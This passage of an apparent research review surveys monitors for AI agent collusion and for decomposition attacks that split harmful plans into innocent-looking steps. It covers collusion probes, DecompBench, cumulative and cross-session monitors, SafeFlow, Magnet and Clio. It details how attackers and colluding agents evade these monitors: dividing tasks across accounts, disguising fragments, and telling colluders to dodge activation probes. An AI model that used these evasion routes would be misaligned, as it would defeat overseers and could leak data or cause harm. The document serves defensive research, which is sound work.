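The researchers corrected this by setting the threshold on one unfamiliar wording before testing on another. The false-alarm rate was then 1.0% for a target of 1%, and 5.6% for a target of 5%. Recall during the discussion was 86%, compared with 93% at the usual threshold.

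Changing the task had a larger effect. A threshold set for 1% false alarms on committees produced 2.5% on code reviews, and one set for 1% on code reviews produced 4.0% on committees. The probes still ranked colluding groups above honest ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.994 and 0.966). An operator could therefore keep the probe and reset only its threshold, which requires honest groups from the new task but no examples of collusion.

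Scores can also shift downwards, which lowers recall. Recall fell from 87% to 71% when the researchers told all the agents that a monitor was reading their activations, and to 55% when they also told the colluders to evade it. False alarms also almost disappeared, and resetting the threshold recovered much of the lost recall. But a real operator might see only that alarms had become rarer and conclude that the agents were behaving better.

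### A checklist for collusion monitors

Mohsin and Rahman turned their findings into nine checks for any collusion monitor, including those that read text.

| Check | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Score all attempts before the outcome is known | The monitor relies on the result |
| Include agents that received the instruction and refused | It detects who received the instruction |
| Score the same messages without the instruction | It depends on the instruction's text or on a refusal note |
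| Compare agents that chose differently under the same prompt | It responds to the prompt, not the choice |
| Try a classifier that knows only details such as message length | Superficial clues are enough to pass the test |
| Measure how much the agents' public positions reveal | The comparison with text monitors is misleading |
| Test a goal that comes from training, without an instruction | The monitor works only on instructed agents |
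| Report recall at 1% and 0.1% false alarms, with enough honest groups | A high AUROC hides a poor alarm |
| Set thresholds for new wordings and tasks | The promised false-alarm rate doesn't hold |

Most of these checks need little computing. The whole study took about 606 hours of computing in total on two ordinary graphics cards. Testing at the 0.1% limit is harder because it requires thousands of honest groups. Even with 3,894 groups, the result at that limit depended on about four false alarms.

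The right checks also depend on the monitor's purpose. A company that wants to find hacked agents may accept flagging refusers, but it still needs to know how often the monitor flags honest coordinators. A company that plans to shut down or retrain colluding agents needs evidence that the monitor can distinguish them from refusers, or it may punish agents that behaved well.

### Replies from the criticised teams

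Neither of the criticised teams appears to have replied publicly. The latest version of Rose and colleagues' paper doesn't cite the study, but it discusses a similar concern. Rose and colleagues put the collusion instruction only in the background text that each colluder receives at the start, so the request just before the vote is identical for all four agents. This removes one obvious clue, but the background text is still in the model's context when it writes, so its activations can still reflect the instruction.

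The researchers can't answer the criticism with their control probe either, because none of the honest agents in the comparison had received an instruction to collude. They acknowledge that they can't directly verify what their main probe detects, but they believe it reflects how each agent understands its role. This is close to Mohsin and Rahman's view, since an agent can understand that it has been assigned the role of colluder and still refuse to collude.

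Rose and colleagues also mention that an agent told to collude may ignore the instruction on moral grounds. Such agents would be a useful comparison because they refuse on their own, whereas Mohsin and Rahman's refusers had a note telling them they had already decided. Rose and colleagues now recommend testing detectors on both instructed and uninstructed collusion.

### Small models and simulated committees

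Mohsin and Rahman used three open models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. A more capable model might represent its decisions more distinctly, or hide them better. Both tasks are short simulated discussions that end in a decision, and one person wrote all the scenarios and instructions. Real agents may work for days with tools, and their collusion does not have to end in a vote.

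Some of the labels are uncertain too. An automatic check suggested that the colluders had not acted on their instruction in 15.4% of the collusion runs, and that refusers had sided with the target in 23.8% of their runs. Nobody checked these cases by hand. The researchers also found that their first set of data sometimes named the wrong option as the colluders' target. They regenerated the affected discussions and their conclusions did not change, but they had already used some of the original replies to train the model with the collusive goal.

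Like Rose and colleagues, Mohsin and Rahman tried their probe on Shi, Zhang and Yang's reviewing agents, which nobody had told to collude. It did no better than guessing (AUROC 0.50). A simple classifier based on word counts reached 0.89, because these agents colluded openly in their messages. Rose and colleagues had found almost no written reasoning about collusion in the same environment, perhaps because they searched only the agents' justifications and later reflections. An operator who read only those justifications and reflections, or relied only on the probe, could have missed the collusion in the messages.

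## How can a harmful plan be recognised when every step looks harmless?

A collusion probe can work only if some agent knows about the collusion. In a divided plan, each agent may do an ordinary job without knowing what the job is for, so a monitor has to infer the plan from the jobs themselves. This can be difficult even when the monitor can see every job.

Suppose somebody wants to leak a firm's salary records. A coordinating agent gives three office agents one request each:

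1. Copy the salary list into the project folder for the annual pay review.
2. Shorten the list in the folder to one page.
3. Email the page in the folder to a contact at another firm.

Office agents might do any of these things on a normal day. The first agent doesn't know that anything will leave the firm, and the third may send the page without looking at it. Together, the agents give a competitor confidential records.

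The requests fit the definition of a distributed plan: together they accomplish the harmful aim *h*, but no single one does. For a monitor that reads messages as they arrive, Pramod and colleagues write this as

P(*h* | *m*ₜ) ≈ 0, but P(*h* | *τ*ₜ₋₁, *m*ₜ) → 1,

where *m*ₜ is the latest message and *τ*ₜ₋₁ is everything before it. The request to email a page is almost no evidence of a leak by itself. It becomes strong evidence only if the monitor remembers what is on the page.

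### The coordinating agent's transcript

Each office agent's transcript contains one of the three requests, while the coordinating agent's contains all of them. Pramod and colleagues therefore call it the natural place to watch. A monitor there can follow the plan as it develops and raise an alarm before the third request goes out. However, that transcript includes only the requests and replies, not what the office agents did in between, such as which files they opened.

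The operator has this transcript only if it runs the coordinating agent. If the coordinator belongs to a customer or runs on another company's service, it looks like any other user in the operator's records, and the operator cannot see its conversations with other services. In the espionage campaign of 2025, people made the main decisions, and Anthropic had to piece the plan together from separate sessions. A group may also have no single coordinator, as in the Hugging Face incident, where agents often passed parts of their assignments to others.

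An operator that runs all the agents can merge their transcripts into one record, ordered by time. Kitaoka, Pham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Red-Teaming Multi-Agent Attacks for Loss-of-Control Risks* that reading a team's transcripts together assumes the monitor already knows which agents belong to the team.

### How harmless do the pieces look?

Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) present DecompBench in *Hidden in Plain Sight*. It is a set of 253 harmful tasks designed to be divided, including stealing data, altering invoices and falsifying audit records. The tasks use working software such as databases, code repositories and file storage. A language model split each task into about six subtasks, for a total of 1,522.

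The researchers showed the subtasks one at a time to three guard models, which are trained to label text as safe or unsafe. On average, the guard models labelled 96.5 to 97.3% of the subtasks benign. A person who checked 150 of the subtasks agreed with 95 to 99% of the labels, depending on the guard model. If a guard model had an independent 3% chance of flagging each subtask, it would flag at least one in about 17% of six-part tasks. The real share may be lower, because several flagged subtasks could come from the same badly divided task.

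The researchers then gave the tasks to seven agents, first whole and then in pieces. They cleared the conversation after each piece to simulate requests from different accounts.

| Result | Six agents, whole tasks | Six agents, divided tasks | Qwen3-Coder-30B, whole tasks | Qwen3-Coder-30B, divided tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent refused | 88–96% | 6–17% | 24% | 2% |
| Agent fully completed the harmful task | 0–3% | 43–68% | 16% | 32% |

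Agents usually failed to complete divided tasks because of mistakes such as malformed commands. Refusals accounted for at most 32% of these failures. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer divided tasks than the smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers attribute this mainly to overthinking.

The refusals of whole tasks suggest that most of these models can recognise the harmful aims when they are stated. Inferring an aim from six neutral subtasks is harder. Kothamasu and colleagues did not test a monitor that reads the whole sequence, and they leave defences to future work. DecompBench contains no innocent tasks, so anyone using it to test such a monitor would need to add some to measure false alarms.

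The pieces of a harmful plan can be "skills" as well as requests. Skills are reusable packages of instructions and tools that operators add to agents. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) reports almost no risk of one kind when agents used skills separately, but attacks succeeded more than 33% of the time when agents combined them. An operator that checks each skill separately could therefore approve a dangerous combination.

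### A limit on every local monitor

A better guard model might notice clues that these three missed. But Hu and Wang (2026) prove in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* that improving the guard model stops helping once harmful fragments look enough like innocent ones.

Their measure of likeness is total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that innocent and harmful fragments fall into any given category. If this distance is at most ε, then for any monitor that reads one fragment,

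recall − false-alarm rate ≤ ε.

A monitor that checks every fragment this way and raises an alarm if any looks suspicious is still limited. With *K* fragments and a false-alarm rate of α for each, its recall on whole plans is at most *K*(α + ε). If plans have three fragments, ε is 0.02 and α is 0.01, the monitor catches at most 9% of them. If false alarms are independent across fragments, it also flags about 3% of innocent three-part jobs.

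False alarms add up over longer jobs. A monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate per step would flag 64% of innocent 20-step jobs. This limit on judging steps separately doesn't apply to a monitor that judges them together, because the combination may look very different from innocent work even if no single step does.

### What a view of all the pieces adds

Hu and Wang tested whether a detector could recognise a malicious program divided into three fragments. They used the detector that comes with AgentDojo, a public benchmark of attacks hidden in the results that agents' tools return. When they split the program without disguising the fragments, the detector still reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.84, because the fragments contained suspicious traces. When they made every fragment look harmless, its AUROC fell to about 0.50. Giving the detector all the fragments joined end to end didn't help. A different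 check, which scored whether the fragments could be grouped and ordered into one object, reached an AUROC of 1.000.

The perfect score depends on the check looking for pieces that fit together, which every attack had and the innocent cases lacked. In real work, innocent pieces, such as three chapters of a report or three parts of a program, also fit together. The result shows that a monitor can recover the missing evidence by comparing fragments, but not that it could score 1.000 on a busy network of agents.

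Other tests in the same paper show how much a monitor's results depend on the innocent traffic used for comparison. One monitor learned what innocent traffic looked like and searched the joined fragments for signs of program code. Its AUROC was 0.874, but it caught only 6% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm limit, 25% at 5% and 36% at 10%. When the innocent traffic included real programming work, a similar monitor's AUROC fell to 0.090 because it nearly always rated the innocent code as more suspicious than the attack. On a harmful instruction written in ordinary language, with no code to find, the AUROC was 0.406.

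Even a monitor that sees every fragment can miss the plan if their combined meaning is disguised. The researchers compared several monitors on 50 attacks of this kind, with a 5% limit on false alarms.

| Monitor | Attacks caught (of 50) |
|---|---|
| Read all the fragments without decoding them | 0 |
| Tried standard ways of decoding them | 0 |
| Asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash to reconstruct the hidden content | 6 |
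| Applied AgentDojo's detector to the full transcript | 10 |
| Knew how the attacker had disguised the fragments | 50 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash flagged 76% of the attacks as suspicious, but also 34% of the innocent cases, and its attempted reconstructions were rarely right. Hu and Wang tried only this model for reconstruction, and a more capable one might do better. The last monitor in the table is a best case, since a real operator would seldom know the disguise in advance.

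The salary leak would be easier to read than these attacks, because all three requests are in plain English. But it would be harder to specify in advance, because a leak can take many forms. A malicious program has to run, which gives a monitor something definite to look for.

### Monitors that reread the whole conversation

If a plan unfolds in plain language within one conversation, a monitor can look for its purpose by rereading everything so far whenever a new message arrives. Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed such a cumulative monitor in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025). It works in three steps:

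1. Add the new request to a list of all the earlier ones.
2. Ask a language model for the probability, from 0 to 1, that the list as a whole is malicious.
3. Raise an alarm if the probability exceeds a threshold.

Chen and colleagues tried several versions of the question. One included a list of harmful categories, others included worked examples, and another asked the model for up to five guesses about the user's goal. They reported that the method worked well even with cheap models, but that inserting unrelated harmless requests made the plan harder to recognise.

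Pramod and colleagues tested this design and several alternatives in 2026. They turned Chen and colleagues' collection of divided tasks into full conversations with an agent, and added harmless requests to half of the harmful ones. This gave them 1,164 harmful conversations and 583 innocent ones. The table shows results with Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a small open model, as the monitor. The last two columns show results when the monitor is allowed to raise false alarms on up to 10% of innocent conversations.

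| What the monitor read and judged | AUROC | Recall | First alarm at the right time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 0.904 | 78% | 33% |
| All requests and tool results so far (Chen and colleagues' simplest version) | 0.945 | 94% | 14% |
| The whole conversation, judging the tasks together | 0.960 | 96% | 17% |
| The whole conversation, judging the agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94% | 43% |
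| Suspicious passages that a first model had picked out | 0.953 | 93% | 50% |

Rereading the whole conversation raised the AUROC by 0.033 to 0.089 compared with reading only the current message, with all nine models that ran both kinds of monitor. The added harmless requests lowered recall only slightly, by 1 to 5 percentage points with Gemma.

But the local monitor in the first row caught 78% of the harmful conversations, so many of them must have contained a step that looked harmful by itself. In 636 of the 1,059 conversations where the researchers could identify a concretely harmful action, the agent took such an action before it committed to the final goal. One agent sent phishing emails and logged in with stolen passwords long before it sent the stolen data to the attacker. These conversations are easier to catch than a plan like the salary leak, so the high recall may not carry over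 to plans whose steps all look harmless.

The cumulative monitors were also tested on conversations written by a single model, including the results of the agent's tools, but a real attacker could adapt to the monitor. Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Hills and others in which an agent spread a hidden task over a series of code changes. Showing monitors more of the history didn't stop it, and only a monitor that tracked how suspicion built up caught it.

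Rereading also takes more computation as a conversation grows. A monitor that rereads the whole conversation at each new message reads a total of 55 messages in a 10-message conversation and 5,050 in a 100-message one. Using a smaller model reduces the computation needed. Both monitors that read the whole conversation kept an AUROC of at least 0.90 on divided tasks even with a 2-billion-parameter model.

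An agent can carry out a harmful plan without noticing it, even when it has read every part. *SEAM* (2026) tested this with agents that operate a computer through its screen. Each screen was harmless, and the harm appeared only when the agent combined facts from several of them. The general-purpose open-weight and flagship agents carried out the harm in 17.5 to 91.6% of runs, although agents could recognise it when asked about the same screens. This supports using a separate monitor whose only job is to assess the pieces together.

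### When should the alarm go off?

An alarm about the salary leak is useless after the email has gone, but a monitor that stops the first request may interrupt a real pay review. Pramod and colleagues therefore count an alarm as well timed only if it comes after the agent first commits to something harmful and before the action that completes the plan.

By this measure, the best monitor in the table raised its first alarm at the right time in only half of the harmful conversations. The timing figures are optimistic because the researchers picked the best threshold after seeing the results. Fixing the threshold beforehand lowered the figures by about 12 percentage points on average with Gemma.

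Most badly timed alarms came too early. When the researchers examined 21 of them, 18 concerned preparations such as drafting a phishing email or searching for a target's login details. Two concerned steps that were already harmful, and one was a mistake. An operator might welcome many of these alarms, so the timing measure understates how useful the monitors are. But an early alarm is based on less evidence, and the agent might still refuse to continue.

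To test this, the researchers made copies of the harmful conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. The monitor that judged the tasks together still flagged 82 to 99% of these copies with nine of the ten models tested. It often rated the refusal as highly suspicious, apparently because the agent had explained what was wrong with the request. The monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged fewer of the copies, but still 28 to 48% with most models.

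Pramod and colleagues count these as false alarms because the agent did nothing harmful. An operator looking for malicious users might disagree, since somebody did try to misuse the agent. As with the collusion probes, the operator has to decide whether to detect harmful requests or harmful acts.

### Following the records instead of guessing the purpose

A monitor could also catch the salary leak by tracking where the salary list goes, without working out anybody's aim. *SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. It labels sensitive sources, such as private files and passwords, and actions that are hard to undo, such as sending data outside or deleting it. When one agent passes information to another, the labels go with it.

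SafeFlow holds back an irreversible action until it has checked all the steps that led to it. In the example, the salary list would be labelled "sensitive" in the first step and keep that label after the second agent shortened the list. The third agent could write the email, but SafeFlow would release it only if the task required sending the records and the recipient was authorised to receive them. Low-risk steps could go ahead without waiting.

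Dai and colleagues tested SafeFlow on four existing collections of attacks on agents. On average, 69.3% of attacks succeeded without a defence and 12.7% succeeded with SafeFlow. The best of three other defences let 27.5% succeed. SafeFlow blocked or disrupted 4.6 to 7.2% of innocent tasks, compared with 8.1 to 18.6% for the other defences. SafeFlow added about nine seconds to each harmful task.

The method works only for harms that someone has described as a forbidden path. It could stop confidential data from leaving the firm, but it couldn't stop three agents from together writing a misleading report from public facts. It would also lose track of the salary list if the agents exchanged it through a channel that the method didn't record. Hu and Wang found a related weakness in a simpler monitor that followed visible paths from untrusted sources to sensitive actions. That monitor's AUROC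 fell to 0.50 when the attack left no such path.

SafeFlow also has an advantage in these tests because it can examine the original request before a planning agent divides it. Someone who sends the pieces separately never writes a single request containing the whole plan. The workflows had only 3 to 10 steps. Rewording the requests to get around the models' safety training raised the attacks' success rate to 19–32%.

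### Ordinary teamwork looks the same

Now suppose the contact's firm handles the payroll. The three requests are the same as before, but no one is leaking anything. An innocent coordinator also divides work into small pieces and tells each agent only what it needs to know. A monitor that treats this as suspicious will flag a lot of normal work.

Innocent jobs that look like leaks can cause most of the alarms, even if they are rare. Suppose a firm's agents complete 100,000 jobs a year. Ten of these leak internal records by sending a summary to an outsider, and 0.5% of the innocent jobs also send one. A monitor that flags every job that does this raises about 510 alarms, of which only 10 are real. Checking recipients against an approved list could clear many of the false alarms. But a summary sent to a new payroll company would still be flagged until somebody added the company to the list,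 and a leak to an approved recipient would be missed.

Studies should therefore test monitors on innocent jobs that closely resemble the harmful ones. Pramod and colleagues used ordinary tasks with several steps, and counted a false alarm if the monitor flagged any message in the conversation. They allowed a false alarm rate of up to 10%, which is high for a system with many users. With Gemma, they tried three monitors on two kinds of attack. In five of the six tests, no usable threshold kept false alarms to 2%, because too many innocent conversations received the highest possible score. Some versions of Chen and colleagues' monitor that used worked examples could not meet even the 10% limit.

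Another test pairs every harmful task with a similar innocent one. Dai and colleagues count a success only if the system completes the innocent task and blocks the harm in the other. A defence that blocks everything therefore scores zero, and one that blocks nothing succeeds only on pairs where the attack fails by itself. With the SafeFlow defence, systems succeeded on 75 to 82% of the pairs, compared with 24 to 35% without a defence. *SEAM* also uses such pairs, and its results show that some agents were safe partly because they did less work. The five proprietary models carried out the harm in at most 3.6% of runs, but three of them also left much of the innocent work undone.

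The innocent cases also need to match the harmful ones in features unrelated to harm, such as length. On R-Judge, a public collection of agents' transcripts, Hu and Wang reached an AUROC of 0.940 with a classifier that used only the lengths of the transcripts and their parts. When they matched the lengths of harmful and innocent cases, the classifier did no better than guessing.

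## How can a monitor find the related pieces among many users' conversations?

A monitor can judge the pieces of a plan together only after they have been gathered. An operator that runs a team of agents can merge their transcripts, but a company with millions of customers doesn't know which conversations belong together, and an attacker can open a separate account for each piece. In the espionage campaign of 2025, Anthropic linked the sessions only after it became suspicious. Brown and colleagues built a monitor that automatically searches for such links while the conversations are still going on.

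### Too many conversations to compare

The most thorough method would compare every conversation with every other. *N* conversations form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so a million conversations form about 500 billion pairs and ten million form about 50 trillion. New messages would arrive faster than the monitor could compare them.

Even a single comparison takes some computation. Software usually compares texts through embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If each list has *d* numbers, regrouping all *N* conversations takes O(*dN*²) operations, so the work grows in proportion to *d* and to the square of *N*. Comparing only the newest request with every earlier conversation takes O(*dN*) operations. With a million conversations and 1,000 numbers in each list, each request still requires a billion multiplications.

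Even for a model that can read very long texts, adding messages from more sessions can make the relevant parts harder to find. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested this approach with Claude models. On a harder set of attacks, visible only across sessions, recall was roughly half what it was on an easier set, although the messages fitted comfortably within the model's limit. The same model did better on both sets when it received only the 50 fragments that a ranking method had scored highest. Each set had just 54 scenarios, so the exact figures matter less than the overall pattern.

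### Sorting requests as they arrive

Brown and colleagues avoid most of the comparisons by sorting requests into clusters of related ones. A librarian does something similar when she puts a returned book on the right shelf without comparing it with every other book in the building. Their monitor is "stateful", meaning that it keeps a record from one conversation to the next. It handles each request in five steps:

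1. A local monitor reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives them a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. Another model computes an embedding of the same text.
3. The system assigns the request to the cluster with the most similar embedding, or starts a new cluster if none is similar enough.
4. It stores the request and its score in that cluster, leaving out duplicates.
5. If the request looks suspicious by itself, or the cluster has accumulated enough suspicion, a cross-agent monitor reads the cluster's most suspicious entries together and decides whether to refuse the request.

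The rule for the third step is

*j*\* = arg max ⟨**e**, **c**ⱼ⟩, for *j* = 1, …, *M*.

Here **e** is the request's embedding, *M* is the number of clusters and **c**ⱼ is the centroid of cluster *j*, a running summary of the embeddings in it. The brackets mean that the system multiplies **e** and **c**ⱼ number by number and adds up the results. "Arg max" selects the cluster with the highest total, *j*\*. The request joins that cluster if the total is at least a threshold, τ, and otherwise starts a new one.

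Suppose a request has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), and three clusters have the centroids (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). The dot products of the embedding with the centroids are 0.60, 0.80 and 0.96. With a threshold of τ = 0.9, the request joins the third cluster, and the system moves that cluster's centroid slightly towards the request. With τ = 0.97, the request starts a new cluster. Setting τ too high can therefore put the pieces of one attack in different clusters, though setting it too low groups unrelated requests together.

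The system measures a cluster's accumulated suspicion by adding up its *k* highest scores. It runs the cross-agent monitor if the sum exceeds one threshold and each of the *k* scores exceeds another. For example, the operator might require three scores of at least 0.3 that add up to at least 1.5. Requests from three accounts with scores of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.45 would then trigger a review, even if a single request would need a score of 0.8 to trigger one alone. The cross-agent monitor is instructed to give more weight to evidence from several sessions than to repetition within one, and not to refuse a request merely because it mentions security flaws.

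The cost of handling a request is

*T* = O(1) + O(*dM* + *M* log *M*) + *qC*.

The first term is the local monitor's computation, which doesn't depend on how many other users there are. The second is the computation needed to compare the request with *M* centroids and sort the results. In the last term, *C* is the cross-agent monitor's computation, and *q* is 1 if the system calls that monitor and 0 if not. With 5,000 clusters and 1,000 numbers per embedding, the comparison takes 5 million multiplications, whereas comparing the request with a million separate conversations would take a billion. The saving depends on having far fewer clusters than conversations, which is likely when many people ask for similar things.

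### Attacks hidden in ordinary traffic

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on 50 distributed attacks, in which agents worked on cybersecurity exercises from separate accounts. They mixed the attackers' conversations with 10 or 100 times as many benign ones, taken from records of coding agents and web chats, and repeated the test with five samples of benign traffic. The monitor had no access to the model that coordinated each attack. They counted an attack as caught, or a benign conversation as a false alarm, if at least one request was refused.

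| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Benign conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Local | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Local | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Local, more sensitive setting | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful, more sensitive setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The stateful monitor did better in every comparison. At the 1.47% false-alarm rate, its advantage of about 11 percentage points amounts to five or six of the 50 attacks, so the true gap could be noticeably larger or smaller. Each of its results comes from a separate run with its own settings, and choosing the best runs afterwards may overstate its performance. Brown and colleagues report that its advantage narrows as benign traffic grows. Their largest test had about 27,200 benign conversations, far fewer than a large provider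 handles.

The local monitor's 75% is much higher than the roughly 20% of distributed attacks that the same model caught in the researchers' first experiment. They don't explain the difference, but the way they count may account for part of it. If an attack has five conversations and a monitor has an independent 20% chance of catching each, it catches at least one of them in 67% of attacks.

This also means that many of the attacks contained a piece that looked suspicious by itself, so the results provide little evidence about plans whose pieces all look innocent.

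### Earlier alarms and longer waits

Brown and colleagues also counted how many harmful steps the attackers completed before the first alarm. In the larger test, attackers completed 25.4 steps under the stateful monitor, about 32% fewer than the 37.2 under the local monitor. These figures are for settings at which the stateful monitor caught 85.0% of attacks and the local monitor caught 68.3%.

These figures are apparently 99th percentiles, which describe the slowest cases. A missed attack counts as if the alarm had come at the end, so a monitor that misses fewer attacks also tends to look faster. An improvement of 12 steps therefore doesn't mean a typical attack ends 12 steps sooner. Even 25 steps may be enough for an attacker to do serious damage.

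For about 99% of requests, the stateful monitor added almost no delay. The others had to wait for the cross-agent monitor, which reads several conversations before it answers. Suspicion triggers this extra check, so some users wait more often than others. A security engineer testing her own company's software would probably wait much more often than someone planning a holiday.

### What a 1.47% false-alarm rate means

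In the larger test, the monitor had a false-alarm rate of 1.47%, refusing something in about 400 of the 27,200 benign conversations. It caught about 33 of the 50 attacks, so it made roughly 12 wrongful refusals for each attack it caught.

Real attacks are presumably much rarer. Suppose a million benign conversations take place alongside ten distributed attacks, and the monitor performs as well as it did in the test. It would catch six or seven of the attacks and wrongly interrupt 14,700 conversations, or about 2,200 for each attack caught. At the more sensitive setting, it would catch eight or nine attacks and wrongly interrupt 43,000 conversations.

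Automatic refusal would therefore be hard to justify at this setting. If false alarms were random, a user who started 50 conversations in a month would have a 52% chance of at least one wrongful refusal that month. In practice, false alarms would fall mostly on people whose work resembles an attack. The researchers' policy prohibited hacking exercises that many people legitimately use for training, and the monitor can block defensive security work, according to a warning in its instructions.

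Having people review the alarms instead would spare users the refusals, but it would take a lot of staff. At five minutes each, 14,700 conversations would take 1,225 hours to review. A provider with a million conversations a day would need more than 150 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. Reviewers could save time by dismissing whole clusters at once, but it is unclear how much, because Brown and colleagues count refused conversations, not clusters.

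Human review is also slow. Agents can complete many steps while an alarm waits in a queue, so an attack might be over before anyone reads the alarm. Like SafeFlow, the system could hold back only the most dangerous actions during the review. An honest user would then lose some time but could still finish the task.

If the monitor refused requests automatically, it would need a false-alarm rate of 0.01% to wrongly interrupt only 100 conversations per million. Brown and colleagues don't report recall at that rate, and their test was too small to measure it well, since 0.01% of 27,200 conversations is fewer than three.

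### Two months of deliberate attacks

Brown and colleagues also had six red-teamers attack successive versions of the monitor over two months to find its weaknesses. The red-teamers could see the suspicion scores and which cluster each request had joined. They made more than 100,000 attempts, using 2,985 sessions and 1,159 user IDs.

The researchers found that related requests could end up in neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review. Ambiguous requests could also stay in a cluster's memory for too long and cause false alarms. So they had the system check a group of related clusters instead of only the nearest one. They also removed duplicates and gave the cross-agent monitor only the most suspicious entries.

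The cross-agent monitor flagged 528 of the 644 sessions (82%) in which red-teamers tried to mislead it through the text it read, and all 29 sessions in which they divided an attack within one conversation. It was also good at detecting ordinary jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. Attackers tended to try variants of the same trick from several accounts, so the monitor could compare them. As related activity built up in other sessions, the monitor became more likely to flag a request. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate stopped rising after the first few thousand words.

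The exercise was a demanding test because the red-teamers knew so much about the monitor. But their repeated attempts gave the monitor much more evidence than an attacker who succeeds on the first try would leave. The exercise also shaped the final design, so it isn't an independent test of that design. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who works very hard at disguise can still complete part of a task.

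### Pieces with little in common

The stateful monitor can link the pieces of an attack only if they resemble each other. In the salary leak from the previous section, the requests to copy a list, shorten a page and send an email would probably join three different clusters, each full of ordinary office work. None of the requests looks suspicious, so the scores in those clusters would hardly rise. The cross-agent monitor might recognise the leak if it received all three requests, but the scores would be too low for the system to call it.

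Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, tried to find related requests by changing the embedding. In their example, someone who wants to sell fake concert tickets asks separately about tickets' security features, home printing, photos for online listings and resale sites. An ordinary embedding places these questions far apart because they concern different subjects. The researchers trained a small model to give similar embeddings to requests that serve the same purpose, using pairs of requests from the same task as matches and requests from other tasks as non-matches.

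The researchers then reworded requests that the embedding model had not seen in training, and measured how many of the other pieces of the same task it ranked among its ten closest matches. It found 65% of them, up from 53% before the training. The best of the other embedding models, which was more than 25 times larger, found 59%. When an 8-billion-parameter model was given a request and its five closest matches, it flagged 77% of the harmful requests. It flagged 78% when given five pieces that really did belong to the same task, so on this test the search was almost as useful as a perfect one.

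Finding the related pieces was harder when other tasks looked similar. Liao and colleagues added the test requests to a collection of 50,000 real users' queries and checked whether each request's closest match came from the same task.

| What the collection also contained | Closest match was correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 95.7% |
| Requests from 24 other tasks | 91.0% |
| Five lookalikes for each test request | 77.2% |

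Lookalike queries made matching much harder than the number of unrelated queries did. With both kinds of distraction present, the five embedding models tested found a correct match for only 51 to 62% of requests from harmful tasks, against 88 to 96% of those from benign tasks. The pieces of an attack that resembles a common kind of work are therefore especially hard to link. The system may also wrongly link an honest user's request to unrelated ones, so that together they look like a plot.

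### Following the account instead of the wording

A provider can also link pieces by who sent them, however different they look. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, keep an inventory for each user ID. Experts first divide each known kind of attack into the components that an attacker would need. After every session, a language model reads only what the agent produced and marks which components it contains. Session *j* gives a list **v**ⱼ of ones and zeros, and the user's inventory is

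**V** = **v**₁ OR **v**₂ OR … OR **v**ₙ,

where a component is 1 if it was 1 in any session. If an attack needs four components and a user's sessions give (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0), the inventory is (1, 0, 1, 0), or two out of four. The monitor raises an alarm when the share exceeds a limit that the operator chooses.

Harmless sessions add nothing to the inventory, and a long gap between sessions doesn't erase anything from it. The method also ignores the user's explanations, which are easy to invent. In a test with 336 scenarios, it caught 75.0% of attacks, compared with 44.6% for a monitor that judged each session separately. A monitor that read only a user's 20 most suspicious messages caught nearly as many, 72.0%.

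The test covered only phishing and incendiary devices. Its results imply that about 95% of *Magnet*'s alarms were correct, but on a set with roughly equal numbers of attacks and innocent cases. That would correspond to a false-alarm rate of 3 to 4%, which is too high for real traffic. Honest users also accumulate components over time, because the inventory never removes them. A web developer, for example, may produce login pages and emails every week. *Magnet* also can't detect an attack whose components nobody has listed.

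Isak and Dressman assume that the attacker uses a single account. They suggest that future versions could link accounts through payment methods, devices or internet addresses, which are harder to multiply than accounts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company has already used such evidence to trace more than 16 million exchanges, from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese AI companies that were using Claude's answers to train their own models. Some of the accounts shared payment methods and coordinated the timing of their requests. Many of the prompts looked harmless individually, but they arrived in huge numbers and targeted the same few abilities.

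That volume made the operations easier to notice. An attack that needs only six requests doesn't produce it. A shared internet address or payment card is weak evidence by itself, because everyone in an office may use the same address and a company may pay for thousands of employees with one card.

### What privacy rules keep apart

All these methods require the provider to keep and search its users' conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) described an earlier Anthropic system that clusters conversations while trying to protect privacy. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. The system groups the summaries by meaning, and a model writes a description of each group. Clio discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any description that still contains private information. Processing 100,000 conversations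 cost about $49.

Clio found a network of automated accounts that were generating keywords for search-engine spam. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the pattern across accounts did. Staff investigated the accounts before Anthropic removed them, because the company didn't act automatically on Clio's clusters.

The privacy protections can hide a distributed plan, because a rule that discards small groups would also discard an attack that used a handful of accounts. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety, it therefore switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results to individual accounts. Even then, Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse. Clio also analyses conversations in batches, an approach Brown and colleagues consider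 too slow and expensive for stopping attacks in progress.

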